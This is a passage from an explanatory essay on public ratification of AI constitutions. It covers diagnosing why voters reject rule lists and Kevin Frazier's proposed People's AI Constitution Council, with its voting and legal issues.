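A rejection shows that more voters preferred the stated alternative, but not why. They may dislike one rule so much that nothing else on the list makes up for it, or accept each rule separately but dislike the combination. They may also object to the process, perhaps because researchers rewrote the statements after the vote or because they don't trust the developer to follow the list. Each case needs a different response, so the organiser should ask everyone who voted no a few questions immediately after the ratification ballot.

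| Question | Answer | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| If you could remove one rule, would you accept the rest? Which one? | Yes, and most people name the same rule | That rule |
| | Yes, but people name different rules | The mixture |
| Which of these rules would you accept if it were the only one? | Nearly all of them | The mixture |
| | Fewer than half of them | These voters lost on most of the rules |
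| Does the final wording match what you voted for? | No | The editing |
| Would you accept the same list if an independent body had run the vote? | Yes | The process |

Voters would answer the first two questions differently in the examples used so far. In the three-cautions example, all 100 voters would accept the list with one rule removed, but 40 would remove the referral, 35 the clarifying question and 25 the warning. Each voter would also accept any of the cautions on its own. In the five-voter example, voters 1 to 3 would each accept only one of the rules on its own, and removing a single rule would at best leave them indifferent.

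People don't always know their own reasons, so an experiment is better evidence than their explanations. If most people name the same rule as their reason, the organiser can show the full list to a random half of a new sample and the list without that rule to the other half. Both halves choose between their list and the same alternative. With 500 people in each half, a difference in acceptance of more than about 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

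### Choosing between whole constitutions

An organiser can also skip the votes on individual rules and ask people to choose between complete documents. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a permanent body for this in June 2026. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026), he calls it the People's AI Constitution Council. It would have 100 randomly selected members, representative of the United States, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI.

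The council would select three constitutions but would not draft any. Candidates could come from leading AI developers, a few research organisations, and members of the public who gather 100,000 electronic signatures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would analyse the candidates and evaluate models trained on them. Developers could use other constitutions, but only those that adopted one of the three would qualify for federal contracts.

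Frazier argues that the public needs a say in such powerful systems, and that many Americans would reflexively reject a decision by Congress. He also notes that Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but the experiment failed because of low turnout. Low turnout is less of a risk for a council whose members serve for two years than for an open vote.

Choosing whole documents prevents mixtures that nobody proposed. In the three-cautions example, YYY could win only if somebody submitted it, and a council with the same preferences would choose almost anything else. But people who choose a document can still be unhappy with most of its contents. If YYY and NNN were the only candidates in the five-voter example, NNN would win, even though on each question a majority disagrees with its answer. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer describe the same conflict between voting on each seat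 in a government and choosing one party to fill them all.

The proposal also gives considerable power to the people who write the options. Developers have the staff and data to produce detailed constitutions, while a group of citizens would need 100,000 signatures just to submit one. If all three winners came from developers, each developer could keep using its own text. Experts from government and industry would also compile the council's briefing materials. Organisers could reduce these advantages by funding independent drafters and letting critics of each candidate constitution address the council.

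Frazier doesn't specify how the council would vote. If each member could vote for three documents, a group of 51 who voted together could choose all three, whereas a proportional method would give the other 49 a good chance of choosing one. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a narrow vote might not reflect what the wider public would choose after the same briefing.

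Frazier says the proposal isn't perfect and its details may contain "fatal flaws". He also warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults the public only for show. The link to federal contracts is meant to give the council's choice real consequences, and may also make the scheme easier to defend in court. McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that AI constitutions contain speech protected by the First Amendment, so a law dictating their values would probably face strict scrutiny in court. They think the government has more freedom as a buyer and can decline to buy models whose constitutions don't meet its specifications.

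Later councils could keep, replace or amend the constitutions they inherit. If they vote on amendments one at a time, they could again end up with a mixture that nobody proposed.
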